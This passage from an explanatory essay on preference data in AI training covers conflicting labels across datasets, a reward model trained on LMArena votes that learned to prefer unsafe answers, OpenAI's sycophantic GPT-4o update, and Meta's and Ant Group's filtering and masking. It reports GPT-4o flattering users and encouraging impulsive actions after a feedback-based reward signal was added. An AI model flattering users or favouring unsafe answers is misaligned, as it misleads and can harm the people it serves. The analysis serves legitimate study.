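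Chua and colleagues didn't train a model. If they had turned their data into preference pairs, many of the labels would have recorded a choice between two answers that the participant found acceptable. A model that learned to favour one of those answers would lose variety, but these participants would still find its answers acceptable. Participants who accepted only the other answer would be worse off.

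### Datasets that reward opposite traits

Developers often combine several preference datasets, and labels typical of one may contradict those in another. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such contradictions without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small network (a sparse autoencoder) represents the difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

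They applied the method to seven datasets. One was LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, and another was a collection of votes on Reddit replies. These are some of the largest contrasts:

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
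| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8% |

Flippant jokes also raised an answer's chances of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in Anthropic's data. Movva and colleagues warn that when a developer mixes such datasets, the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. The outcome presumably depends on how many pairs each dataset contributes and on whether the model can infer from the prompt which preferences apply.

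The LMArena votes against refusals reflect a real preference rather than carelessness. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found refusals of toxic requests losing to answers that often contained unsafe material. LMArena's visitors write their own prompts, and someone who asks for explicit text is unlikely to vote for a chatbot that declines to write it. The same visitors would probably vote the same way again, but their preference conflicts with what a developer wants from a safe model.

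Movva and colleagues tested the effect of these votes by training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on LMArena's data and scoring it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, and changes in the other scores, including those for mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

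This study gives the clearest evidence among the dataset studies here that patterned labels from real people do harm, because the two reward models were trained on the same pairs and only the labels differed. It doesn't show the effect of discarding the 1,000 pairs, so it doesn't measure the pairs' marginal value. The researchers also didn't train a language model with either reward model.

Some patterns are accidents of how people collected the data. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34% less often. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability,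 even in answers to questions about the environment.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company soon found that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

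OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

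A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the flattering answer scores 0.14 points lower overall. With 40%, it scores 0.02 points higher. Reinforcement learning can then amplify even a slight advantage, as Shapira and colleagues' calculations showed.

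This can happen even when neither signal is noisy. A thumbs-up for flattery may accurately record what the user enjoyed at that moment. The conflict is between criteria, as in Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but here it arose between two reward signals rather than between labels on the same pair.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company saw good results in their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to reward agreement in training data, they will probably reward it in such a test too. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

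The episode is limited evidence about preference data because it had no control group. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and hasn't published a comparison with a version of the update that left out the thumbs signal. It called its explanation an early assessment. The account makes it plausible that user feedback contributed to the harm, but doesn't show how much.

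### Filtering and masking at Meta

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes precautions Meta took when training its Llama 3 models. Annotators marked the preferred answer in each pair as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained its reward model and its DPO models only on pairs from the top two levels and discarded the rest because their answers were too similar. For DPO, it also mainly used the latest batches of data. The answers in these batches came from the best models of earlier rounds, so they resembled what the model being trained would write.

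Meta also left certain formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. These tokens mark where a message starts and ends and whom it is for. When they counted towards the loss, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that tokens common to both answers produce conflicting training signals, since DPO pushes their likelihood up in the preferred answer and down in the dispreferred one.

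That can't apply equally to every shared token. If both answers begin with the same token after the same prompt, DPO raises and lowers its probability by the same amount, and the two changes cancel exactly. The token that ends a message follows different text in each answer, so DPO raises the chance of stopping after the preferred text and lowers it after the dispreferred text. If the model represents the two endings similarly, these changes interfere without cancelling exactly, and the model may stop too early or too late. The same overlap between gradients causes likelihood displacement, which Meta tried to counter by adding an SFT term with a weight of 0.2.

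Ant Group made nearly the opposite choice for its Ling models. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the developers built pairs of answers with identical reasoning but different layouts to correct poor formatting. They masked everything except the formatting so that DPO wouldn't penalise valid reasoning in the rejected answer. According to the report, this stage of training reduced formatting errors. In both cases the developers excluded the tokens they didn't mean to compare. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to ordinary text by masking the most frequent tokens, about 50 token types in one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

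Meta also gives no results for a Llama 3 model trained on all four levels of preference, or for one trained without masking, so readers can't tell how much each precaution helped. Companies are more likely to explain a failure that users have noticed than one they caught in testing or never detected, so public accounts are a poor guide to how often preference data does harm.

Laboratories keep most of their preference data private. Anthropic's comparisons from 2022 are public, and many of the studies above use them, but they come from a small group of crowdworkers who judged much weaker models than today's. OpenAI and Meta haven't released the preference data for GPT-4o and Llama 3, so outside researchers can't count the contradictory labels in it or train a model without them.
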